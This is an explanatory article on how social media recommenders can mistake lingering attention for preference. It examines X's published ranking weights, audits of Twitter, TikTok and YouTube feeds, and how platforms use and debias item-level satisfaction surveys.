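| Enjoyment in the moment | Unwanted | Unwanted |
| Match with interests | Unwanted | Wanted |
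| Time well spent | Unwanted | Wanted, if the clip shows a danger they can avoid |
| Intention to return | Little effect | Perhaps slightly higher |
| Agreement with one's values | Depends on the user, for example on how much they value the victims' privacy | Wanted, if they care most about safety |

Enjoyment is the simplest target, but it excludes serious news that people want to have read. Matching items to a person's interests avoids that problem only if the list of interests is not based on viewing time. Otherwise, someone who looks at three crashes for a long time will be listed as interested in crashes. People judge whether their time was well spent afterwards, so this target can count an unpleasant but useful clip as wanted. Intention to return is a judgement about the whole service, so one clip will rarely change it.

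Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried the last target, using a psychological theory of 19 basic values, such as caring and achievement. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post in a participant's X feed, and participants chose which values to raise or lower. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's own, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order. Participants could tell the two versions apart, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. This shows that people can express their values in a ranking, but not that they are happier with the result.

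The best evidence on how much the choice of target matters comes from Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then trained models to predict both answers. A new group of 6,488 participants reacted to 42 posts of news articles, and each received one recommendation, which was either the article the models predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or a random one. Participants could choose to read the recommended article or a random pick from ten, but everyone read the recommended one whatever they chose. The table covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. All ratings are out of 7.

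| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but valued them more. Models targeting ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while those targeting actual preferences were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The difference in intention to use the service again was small, and the experiment didn't track whether anyone did. Each person read only one article, so the results can't show how people would feel after a month of such recommendations.

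For articles like these, a company has to choose between enjoyment and later approval. The crash clip is an easier case because the horrified user's long look doesn't count as a preference under enjoyment, interests or time well spent, and doesn't clearly count as one under any of the five targets. A team can therefore treat that look as an error without first deciding which target is best.

### Who decides what is good for the user

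All these targets can be criticised as paternalistic, as can discounting long looks at horror. The usual reply is that the user makes the judgement. Khambatta and colleagues make this point about their own system, which learned what each person ideally wanted instead of applying one standard to everyone. Ranking by time isn't neutral either, since it favours the user's impulses over their later opinion.

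This reply is convincing when the user has stated a wish and can withdraw it, but weaker when the company predicts the wish. Participants in the main experiment never told the system their ideals. The models inferred those ideals from 42 reactions and from what other people had said. The reply also lacks a reason why later approval should outweigh enjoyment when the same person reports both. A company could reasonably let users decide how much weight each gets.

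People asked what they want can also answer with what they think others ought to see. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, who each built a news feed from a set of 15 Facebook posts. The researchers had them build it for a fictional character, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, to discourage respectable answers about their own habits. They also ranked the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking even less than random selections did.

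Participants mostly talked about balance and accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. Most were more satisfied with their own feed than with the engagement ranking, but four built feeds close to that ranking. Two did so deliberately, by thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust. The study is decent evidence of what young adults think a news feed should contain, but it only weakly shows what they would want to scroll through themselves.

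Following stated wishes may also have side effects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit of Twitter, found that engagement ranking did not serve users' stated preferences, particularly for political tweets. It also warned that ranking by stated preferences could show people more of what they already believe. The feeds in the 2026 study were about as politically mixed as those ranked by engagement, but the researchers had supplied content from both sides, and participants were choosing for somebody else.

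### Wishes that people do not act on

Another objection is that stated wishes are aspirational. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) report that one of them chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They argue that a system should aim for the lasting value of what people watch, not of what it recommends. In their model, people choose by a weighted average of an item's lasting value and its immediate appeal, and their options include things they could do elsewhere.

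Suppose that someone gives lasting value a weight of 30% and immediate appeal 70% (the numbers are invented).

| Option | Lasting value | Immediate appeal | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long classic film | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Good comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Crash clips | 1 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 7 | 5.2 |

If the service recommends only the film, this person goes to the other app and gets a value of 1. If it recommends the comedy, they watch it and get 5. If it adds the crash clips, they watch those instead and get 1 again. The best recommendation also depends on the alternatives. For example, the author eventually watched *Lawrence of Arabia* on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues note that their model suits Netflix and YouTube better than social feeds, where people consume most of what they are shown almost instantly.

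The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues gives the objection some support. Only 40% of people chose the article that matched their predicted ideals, so most preferred a random one. But everyone had already read their article when they rated whether their time was well spent, so approval of the articles that matched people's ideals was more than an intention to read them someday.

The 2026 study can't show how common a serious gap between wishes and behaviour is, because its test for a gap was lenient. Before the interviews, participants spent a minute reacting to eight posts in a mock feed. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap if someone had engaged with a low-quality kind of post and then given that kind one coin or none. An even split would give each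 post 1.25 coins, so one coin is only slightly less than an even share. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this test, and the researchers invited only those 34 to interviews.

The aspiration objection applies mainly to things people say they want and then avoid, and it has less force against a request to see less of something. A user who asks to see fewer crashes hasn't claimed to want *Lawrence of Arabia*, and the feed can show jokes and guitar lessons instead. Such requests can still go out of date. One of the young adults pointed out that people may feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. Similarly, someone who wants to see no crashes in the week a friend is hurt may want news about road safety a month later.

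## Finding out whether a feed makes the mistake

A long look at a crash clip is a problem only if the feed responds by showing more crashes. It may not, because the ranking formula could give viewing time very little weight, or other signals could cancel it out. Investigators can check by reading the formula, comparing what the feed shows with what its users say they want, or running automated accounts that behave identically except for how long they look.

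| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scoring rule | Whether a long look raises a post's score, and by how much | How often unwanted posts get high scores in practice |
| Comparing the feed with users' statements | Whether people receive things they say they don't want | Which signal is responsible |
| Varying viewing time alone | Whether longer looks cause the feed to show more of the same | Whether a real person would have welcomed it |

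### The weights in X's code

X, formerly Twitter, first published enough of its code for outsiders to read its ranking formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that the 2023 formula did not appear to include a prediction of whether the user would pause on a tweet. The institute welcomed this because ranking by such predictions would spread "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking".

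The current formula includes viewing time. X released the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an English walk-through of the same code, gives the same figures for likes, replies, copied links and reports, and adds the weight on viewing time. The table shows some of the roughly sixty weights.

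| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Send in a direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the model's estimate of how likely this viewer is to take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. After the release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added a comment to the code to explain how the weights work. In it, Antipov reports, X also notes that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. So if someone has a 2% chance of liking an average post, that chance adds 0.01 to the score, while the chance of a report subtracts less than 0.005.

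The small weight on viewing time can have a large effect because it multiplies a number of seconds rather than a probability. One extra second raises the score as much as an extra 0.8 percentage points in the chance of a like. Ten extra seconds are equivalent to 8 percentage points, which is a lot when most people scroll past most posts without pressing anything. This assumes that the model predicts viewing time in plain seconds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the contribution in real requests also depends on how the system scales its predictions.

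### A crash and a guitar lesson under X's rule

Suppose a post with a crash video and one with a guitar lesson compete for a place in someone's feed. For the crash post, the model predicts a 1% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply, a 0.01% chance of a report and 20 seconds of viewing. For the lesson, it predicts an 8% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply, no chance of a report and 12 seconds of viewing. These predictions are invented, and the calculation leaves out all other actions.

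| Term | Crash | Guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 × 0.02 = 0.100 | 5 × 0.002 = 0.010 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 × 20 = 0.080 | 0.004 × 12 = 0.048 |
| Report | −234 × 0.0001 = −0.023 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.162** | **0.098** |
| Score without viewing time | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Score without replies | 0.062 | 0.088 |

The crash scores well above the lesson. Removing viewing time from the formula roughly halves both scores but keeps the crash first, whereas removing replies puts the lesson first. A team that had read about the dangers of dwell time might remove that term, find crashes still at the top of the feed, and wrongly conclude that people want them.

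People may reply to a crash video to blame one of the drivers, attack the person who stopped to film, or ask whether anyone survived. Writing a reply takes more effort than looking, so a reply is better evidence of a strong reaction, but it is no better evidence of whether that reaction was positive or negative.

The negative weights could correct the order if the model predicted enough negative actions. With the other predictions unchanged, the lesson would rank above the crash if the predicted chance of a user reporting the crash rose from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,700. A chance of about 1 in 680 that the user would press "not interested" would also be enough, though such buttons may not work well in practice. The risk of a wrong order is greatest for posts that people find unpleasant but not objectionable enough to report or dismiss.

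### Angry replies and outraged shares

Elon Musk, who owns X, acknowledged the same problem with sharing. In a post of 2 September 2024, quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Reveals How X Algorithm Works*, he explained that the algorithm treats interaction with a post as a sign that the person wants more like it. He called forwarding a post to friends one of the strongest signals, because it takes effort. But if someone forwarded the post out of outrage, he wrote, "we are currently not smart enough to realise that".

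The weights that X published two years later still reward sharing heavily. A 1% chance that the user will copy the link adds 0.2 to a post's score, which is more than the total score of the crash post above. The published formula has no term for why someone shares a post. The model could in principle learn something about the reason indirectly, for example if people who share in outrage also tend to mute the author, but the formula rewards the predicted share whatever the reason.

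X changed how it uses replies. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, who had recently left his job as X's head of product, responded to research on the company's feed in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He agreed that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people to anger. He wrote that X knew angry replies were bringing people more ragebait, so in July it gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on posts by friends. He said this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

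According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the boost in the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. It applies only to original posts by people the user follows who also follow the user. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author.

These adjustments can change the order in the example. If a friend posted the guitar lesson and a stranger posted the crash, the lesson's score rises to 0.128 and the crash's falls to 0.121, so the lesson ranks just above the crash. But if the friend had posted the crash, its score would rise to 0.462. The adjustments favour friends' posts whether or not people will be glad to have seen them. They probably reduce ragebait because most ragebait comes from strangers.

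The post that 404 Media quotes did not explain how X measured the claimed tenfold reduction in ragebait, or say whether users were happier afterwards. Bier also described the aim somewhat differently in a July announcement. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes him as saying that friends had been appearing too rarely in people's replies, which made the reply section feel like a battleground among strangers.

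### What the code leaves out

Reading the weights is easy and shows exactly which reactions the formula rewards, but not what the model predicts for real people. In the worked example, the result depends entirely on a predicted 2% chance of a reply to the crash, and only someone with access to the running model could check whether such predictions are common.

In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann considers the newer version of X's code less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions contained visible preferences, such as one for Musk's posts, while the newer version leaves the selection to a large trained model. A model can learn to favour shocking posts without any line of code that mentions them.

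Published weights can also go out of date quickly. In October 2026 Musk announced two further changes to the algorithm. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes them as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. X may therefore no longer use the August weights, though the method of checking them is the same.

A company's engineers can learn much more than outsiders. They can take posts that users said they did not want, retrieve the model's predictions for those users at the time, and split each score into its terms, as in the table above. If viewing time supplied most of the score for these posts and much less for posts users welcomed, that would be good evidence that viewing time is distorting the rankings. The same breakdown would show whether replies or shares were responsible instead, before anyone spent months building a better model of dwell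 time.

### Asking Twitter's users about two timelines

Researchers can compare a feed's choices with users' own opinions without access to its code. Milli and colleagues did this for Twitter, before it became X, in an influential study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each user with those the user would have seen in a newest-first timeline of followed accounts, and asked the user about both.

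The newest-first timeline is a useful baseline because it reflects whom the person chose to follow, not what Twitter predicted they would react to. Compared with it, Twitter's ranking amplified emotional tweets and tweets hostile to people on the other side of politics. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that group. They also did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. A company that looked only at clicks, likes and replies would have had no reason to notice these problems.

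Milli and colleagues then reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the amount of angry, partisan and hostile content, at the risk of showing people more of what they already believed. They calculated the new order but didn't test it in a live feed, so the study can't show how people would have behaved if they had used it for weeks.

Twitter has since replaced the ranking system that was audited, but the audit remains relevant because the formula the company published in 2023 apparently did not include viewing time. If so, a feed can amplify things people don't want using only the actions they take on purpose. That agrees with the worked example, in which the crash stayed on top after the dwell term was removed. The omission would also mean that the audit provides little evidence about dwell time itself.

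### What people value and what they reply to

In Lin's experiment with a simulated feed, people looked longer at sensational posts but were less likely to press any of their buttons. On a live platform, the buttons can have the opposite problem. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with the sample matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

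Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, based on the theory of 19 basic values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used in their re-ranking experiment. They then installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user has chosen, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. The researchers labelled the values that each post expressed, then tested whether the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that matched the user's answers.

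Users' values were negatively correlated with the values in the posts that the algorithm amplified. People had not simply chosen to follow accounts they disagreed with, because posts from followed accounts mostly reflected their values. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a first-person account of the research, reports that, in general, the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about caring for people, concern for distant strangers, being dependable and protecting nature.

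Most interactions with the posts were likes, and people liked and reposted many that agreed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they often went to posts that clashed with the user's values. The algorithm amplified posts that more closely resembled the ones people had replied to than the ones they had liked, which suggests that it was learning more from replies.

X's later weights, 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, show how a rare action can matter this much. If 68 of 1,000 interactions were replies and the rest were likes, the replies would contribute 340 points and the likes 466. Replies would then supply about 42% of the total despite being less than 7% of the actions. This example combines behaviour from 2024 with weights from 2026, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reconstruct the feed that participants saw.

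Epstein told 404 Media that the meaningful mismatch in the study appeared in replies in particular. A mismatch mainly in replies is easier to fix than one across all engagement, because a platform could keep learning from likes and reposts while relying less on replies. Some summaries of the study claim more than it found. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), for example, reports that disagreement makes people more likely to engage with a post.

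The study was also observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. X might push certain kinds of post to everyone, for instance because they are popular or because the platform has a lot of them, and these would clash with some users' values whatever those users did. This alternative is especially plausible for the difference between the parties. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, which the researchers attribute to Democrats' greater tendency to reply to posts they object to. But Epstein also told 404 Media that there may just be more right-wing content on X. Bier's admission supports the explanation based on replies, since he had presumably seen the company's data.

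A post can clash with someone's values and still be one they want to see. Someone who cares deeply about protecting nature may want to read about a politician who plans to drill in a national park, and might be glad that X showed them the post. To find out whether people wanted the posts they saw, the researchers would have had to ask about individual posts, as Milli and colleagues did. The two studies complement each other, since Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions to particular tweets and the other study measured their values, which are more stable and which no single tweet could sway.

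Neither study shows whether long looks have the same effect as angry replies. To find out, researchers have to vary only how much time an account spends on each post.

### Changing only the viewing time

Researchers can test whether a feed mistakes attention for preference by using automated accounts, often called sock puppets. A script opens the app, scrolls and watches as a person would, and records every recommended item. Because the script controls what the account does, researchers can vary a single behaviour, which is impossible with real users.

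Researchers could run a simple test for the crash problem with two new accounts on identical phones, in the same place and at the same time. They don't like, search for or follow anything on either account. On one account they watch every crash clip for 20 seconds, and on the other they leave each crash clip after two seconds. They treat all other videos the same way on both. After a few days, they count how many crash clips each account receives in its next 200 videos.

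Suppose the account that lingers receives 30 crash clips and its twin receives 14. Some of that difference could be chance, so the researchers also need pairs in which both accounts behave identically, to measure how much their feeds differ anyway. If those pairs often differ by 15 clips, a difference of 16 in one test pair proves very little, and the test needs many more pairs. Accounts that linger on guitar lessons would also help. If lingering increases guitar lessons as much as it increases crashes, the system is responding to viewing time in general and doesn't give extra weight to shocking material.

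Even a perfect result would show only that watching crash clips for longer makes the feed show more of them. Measuring how often that response is a mistake requires evidence from people, because a script has no preferences. A real person who watched every crash for 20 seconds might like such videos, in which case the system would be right to show more.

A company can run a more controlled version of the test if its model uses each person's recent history to rank posts, as LinkedIn's does. Engineers could copy a real history, shorten the recorded viewing times for one kind of post, and have the model score the same candidates again. Any change in the order would come from viewing time alone, without the random variation that affects outside audits. This method would miss the slower effects that appear when the model retrains on new behaviour, so if those effects compound, its estimate would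 be lower than a live test's.

### Results from YouTube and TikTok

*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) applied the idea to YouTube's feed of short videos. The researchers collected 1,000 starting videos on each of four subjects: the Russia–Ukraine war, the South China Sea dispute, Russia in general and China in general. From each starting video, a script followed recommendations to a depth of 50 videos, using different watching patterns. The researchers used the resulting 400,000 recommendations to examine how watch time affected the relevance of later videos.

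This experiment's size is a strength, as is its comparison of conflicts with calmer subjects from the same regions. However, the script did not log in, so it could test only how YouTube responds within a session, not how it responds to someone with years of viewing history. Relevance to the starting subject also does not show whether a viewer wanted the videos. Someone who keeps receiving videos about a war may be following it closely, and someone who stops receiving them may have wanted more.

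The most direct evidence on viewing time comes from TikTok. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated experiments with automated accounts three years after the originals. In the new tests, watching a video influenced later recommendations more than any other action did, and the influence grew when the account watched for longer or rewatched the video. Longer viewing in these tests led TikTok to recommend more of the same kind of video, which is the causal link that the crash example requires.

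Other evidence suggests that buttons have more influence. *AutoLike* (2025), which describes a tool for auditing TikTok, cites an analysis of data donated by real TikTok users. That analysis classed 30% to 50% of the videos they received as personalised and found that likes and follows led to the most personalisation. The two results may both be right, since they come from different times and methods. The effect of real users' likes is also hard to separate from the effects of everything else they do, because people who like a video have usually watched it for longer too.

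*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* examined the data TikTok held about the study's automated accounts, requested under European privacy law. The records suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. Following did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for accounts that were not automated. If TikTok discarded these actions, watching would look more influential relative to them than it is for a real person using a phone. The finding that longer watching had a greater effect is more reliable, because it compares only different watch times.

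Small changes in the scripts and the choice of subject also affected the results. The researchers therefore recommend repeating audits over time, on several platforms and with more realistic accounts. Two audits from 2026 try to be more realistic in different ways. One of them, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), tests TikTok's user controls in the mobile app, where most earlier audits had used the website. It also cautions that a control may have an effect large enough for an audit to detect but still smaller than users expect.

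*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) follows accounts for 15 days. Each account begins by showing an interest in a political topic, waits a day for the system to respond, then scrolls for an hour a day. A separate program decides which videos the imagined user would interact with. The account skips the rest after one or two seconds, because an instant skip might look automated and a longer view might count as interest.

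That precaution shows that auditors now think a few seconds of hesitation can affect a feed enough to contaminate an experiment. But the audit wasn't designed to measure the effect of lingering alone. Its accounts had already shown an interest in the topic, and what they watched depended on what the program predicted the user would like, so any drift in their feeds would reflect all of this behaviour. The audit also doesn't model someone who stares at things they dislike, because its simulated user watches only suitable videos for longer.

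None of these experiments measures how many unwanted videos an extra ten seconds of attention brings to a typical person, though the TikTok result makes it reasonable to expect some. That result and the laboratory evidence that people look long at many things they find unpleasant provide evidence for the two halves of the mechanism, but no experiment has yet shown both in the same people.

### Feeds of people with eating disorders

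People with eating disorders are among those this mechanism could harm most. They may look at videos about dieting or extreme thinness out of fear, habit or comparison with their own bodies, and later wish they had never seen them. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) compared the TikTok feeds of people with and without eating disorders, and found that those with eating disorders received far more videos about dieting and eating disorders.

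This shows a difference in exposure but doesn't establish its cause. People with an eating disorder may also search for such videos, like them, or follow accounts that post them. Some want support from others with the same illness. Any of these actions could lead TikTok to show more videos on the subject, and comparing two groups can't separate their effects from the effect of lingering. A correlation between harmful videos and worse symptoms would be ambiguous too, because the illness could lead people to the videos, the videos could worsen the illness, or both.

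*TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the research, reports that the most common method is to collect videos and classify their themes. This method can show that harmful material is on the platform, but not why it reached a particular person.

Classifying videos is also difficult for recommenders. *Blurring the Boundaries* examines whether TikTok posts with hashtags about eating disorder recovery contain elements that encourage the illness, and tests whether recovery posts and harmful ones tend to appear in the same people's feeds. If a recommender can't distinguish the two, someone who watches a recovery video with real interest could be shown harmful videos as a result. The system would have correctly inferred that the person wanted more videos like the one they had just watched, but misjudged which videos were similar. Giving less weight to long viewing times would not fix this and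 might also remove helpful videos.

Young people often blame the way platforms interpret attention. Those interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* said that looking at something out of curiosity, concern or disagreement, or to support somebody else, still brought them more of it. The 17 young adults in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, who had all experienced disordered eating, gave similar accounts of TikTok. These reports are valuable because only the person watching knows why they looked. But users can't see which of their actions changed the feed. Someone who remembers staring at a video may have forgotten searching for something similar the week before.

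Researchers could learn more about the cause from viewing records donated by people who have had an eating disorder. *AutoLike* cites an earlier collection of records donated by 347 TikTok users, which includes how much of each video they watched. With enough records, researchers could look for days when someone watched a dieting video for unusually long but did not search, like or follow, and check whether more such videos appeared the next day. A bad day might still explain both the long viewing and whatever the person did next, so researchers would have to confirm the result with automated accounts. They would also need each person's own opinion of the videos.

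## Asking people what they thought of an item

The simplest way to find out whether someone welcomed a crash clip is to ask them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites his remark and reports that five of the seven platforms at an industry workshop already used surveys about individual items.

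A company usually surveys a small random sample of viewers, with a single question about one video. Most people ignore the question, and the company also has to rank millions of videos it has never asked a given user about. It therefore needs a good question, a rule for when to ask it, a correction for differences between people who answer and people who don't, a model that predicts the missing answers, and a way to use those predictions in the ranking.

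### Choosing the question

The table gives questions used by Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The wording comes from *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The last column is a guess at how someone who watched the crash clip in horror might respond.

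| Company | Question | Likely answer from the horrified viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | To what extent does this video match your interests? | Not at all |
| Meta | Was this video worth your time? | Barely, or somewhat if it taught them something |
| Meta | How likely are they to return to the platform for more posts like this? | Unlikely, unless they are thinking of the app in general |
| Kuaishou | Are you satisfied with this video? | Dissatisfied, or uncertain |
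| TikTok | Did they like the video? | No |
| TikTok | Is the video suitable for TikTok, and if not, why? | Perhaps unsuitable, because it is violent or disgusting |

The best question depends on what the company counts as preference, but small changes in wording can also change what a question measures. In the picture-viewing experiments, people found stirring pictures interesting whether they were pleasant or not. A survey that asked whether a video was "interesting" could therefore measure attention rather than preference, as viewing time can. Asking whether videos "match your interests" at least directs people to their lasting tastes.

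Workshop participants had often found that users answered very differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a video was "worth your time", for example, barely separates good videos from excellent ones, because both easily meet that standard. YouTube has addressed this with a scale on which four of the five options are favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

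TikTok's question about suitability is unusual because it collects reasons. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" sees a second page with options such as disgusting, hateful, violent, sexually suggestive and uninteresting. Someone who stared at a video of an infected wound can say that it disgusted them. However, many unwanted videos are suitable for the platform, so this question can't replace one about preference.

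### Choosing when to ask

Meta showed the surveys in *Retentive Relevance* immediately after a video, with a playable thumbnail to remind people what they were judging. It chose the videos at random, regardless of whether the person had watched, reacted to or skipped them. Kuaishou shows its question at the bottom of the player while the video is running, and people answer with one tap. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

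Li and colleagues reasonably wanted answers based on a meaningful amount of viewing, since someone who saw one second of a guitar lesson can't say much about the teaching. But Kuaishou's rule means it seldom hears from people who left immediately. Suppose 1,000 people receive a clip, 800 leave within two seconds, and 120 of the 200 who stay are satisfied. If everyone who sees the question answers it, Kuaishou's rule gives a satisfaction rate of 60%. Asking all 1,000 would give 12%, assuming the 800 who left were not satisfied.

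The rule does less harm when the aim is to find videos that people watch for a long time but don't want, because someone who watches a crash for 20 seconds has passed the seven-second mark and can be surveyed. Kuaishou can ask the people who stayed whether they were glad they did, but for those who left sooner it has to rely on the fact that they left.

### Correcting for who answers

People who answer surveys differ from those who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that users answered about 2% of the surveys in a large recommender system at Google. More satisfied users were more likely to respond, so a model trained on the raw answers would learn mostly from satisfied users.

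The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. A second model estimates how likely each person was to answer, and each answer then counts in proportion to 1 divided by that probability. For example, suppose a company shows 10,000 people a survey about crash clips. Of these, 2,000 are keen answerers and 8,000 are reluctant. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Keen answerers | Reluctant answerers |
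|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance of answering | 10% | 1% |
| Answers received | 200 | 80 |
| Answers that want more crash clips | 120 | 16 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 100 |

Before weighting, 136 of the 280 respondents (49%) want more crash clips. After weighting, the 120 keen respondents among them represent 1,200 people and the 16 reluctant ones represent 1,600, so the estimate falls to 2,800 in 10,000, or 28%.

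The large weights also mean that one reluctant answerer who taps the wrong button moves the estimate by a percentage point. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore limited the weights to a fixed range, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the bias. If the company in the example capped the weights at 50, its estimate would be 33%.

TikTok uses the same method. Yu and colleagues found that the number of surveys someone has answered before is one of the most important predictors of whether they will answer another. They tested the correction on the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. For the question about liking a video, they measured how often the model predicted a higher chance of dislike for a disliked video than for one that wasn't disliked. The correction raised this from 71% to 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also raised the share of complaints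 about sexual content that the model predicted in this group from about a quarter to about half. These tests still cover only people who answered, even if they were unlikely to.

The correction improved results in live tests at both companies. At Google, signs of dissatisfaction fell overall, and fell more among people who rarely respond. At TikTok, the share of answers that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%.

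Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, explains what goes wrong when the opinion itself affects whether someone responds. In the crash-clip example, suppose reluctant people who want more of the clips answer 2% of the time, and the other reluctant people answer about 0.9% of the time. The company would get the same 280 answers and the same 28%, but the true figure would be 20%.

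Bailey's remedy is to randomly vary how strongly people are encouraged to respond. In 2022, pollsters offered a random group of adults in Wisconsin $30 to take part. If extra encouragement changes the average answer, the opinion probably affects who responds, and a statistical model can estimate by how much. When Bailey applied this approach to an American survey from 2019, estimated support for Donald Trump in the Midwest was 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary weighting. A platform could apply a similar method to its feed by making the survey more prominent for a random group of users. But the method assumes that encouragement works equally well on people of every opinion, and a more prominent survey might appeal most to people with a complaint.

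None of these methods can recover the opinions of people who had no chance to answer. The 800 people who left the clip within two seconds never saw Kuaishou's question, so they gave no answers to weight.

### Predicting the missing answers on Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses a survey to rank Facebook Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. It asks people in randomly chosen sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It receives thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for sampling and non-response, and converts each to a yes or no.

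Thousands of answers are far too few to train a large recommender from scratch, so Meta trained a small additional model, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, on top of its main one. The small model estimates the probability of a favourable answer from the main model's predictions of likes, shares and viewing, along with some information about the user and the video. It might learn, for example, that videos with a long predicted watch time but almost no chance of a like often get low ratings.

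Meta compared the new model's predictions with people's actual answers, and did the same for its earlier rules for guessing interests.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that were found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The 48.3% is the precision of what Meta calls "previous interest heuristics", not of watch time. A well-designed score based on watch time might have done better or worse.

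The three measures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched people's interests. The earlier rules were therefore only a little more precise than picking videos at random, and predicting "no match" every time would have been slightly more accurate. Out of 1,000 videos, the earlier rules would label 369 as matches, 178 of them correctly. The survey model would label 411 as matches, 260 of them correctly. That is a big improvement, but the model would still wrongly label about 150 videos as matches.

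Meta uses the prediction in two places. In the final ranking, it is one more input to the formula, so videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost and those with low predicted interest move down. Before that step, it helps rebuild each person's interest profile, which determines which candidates the system retrieves. This second use matters because the final ranking can promote a guitar lesson only if the system has retrieved it.

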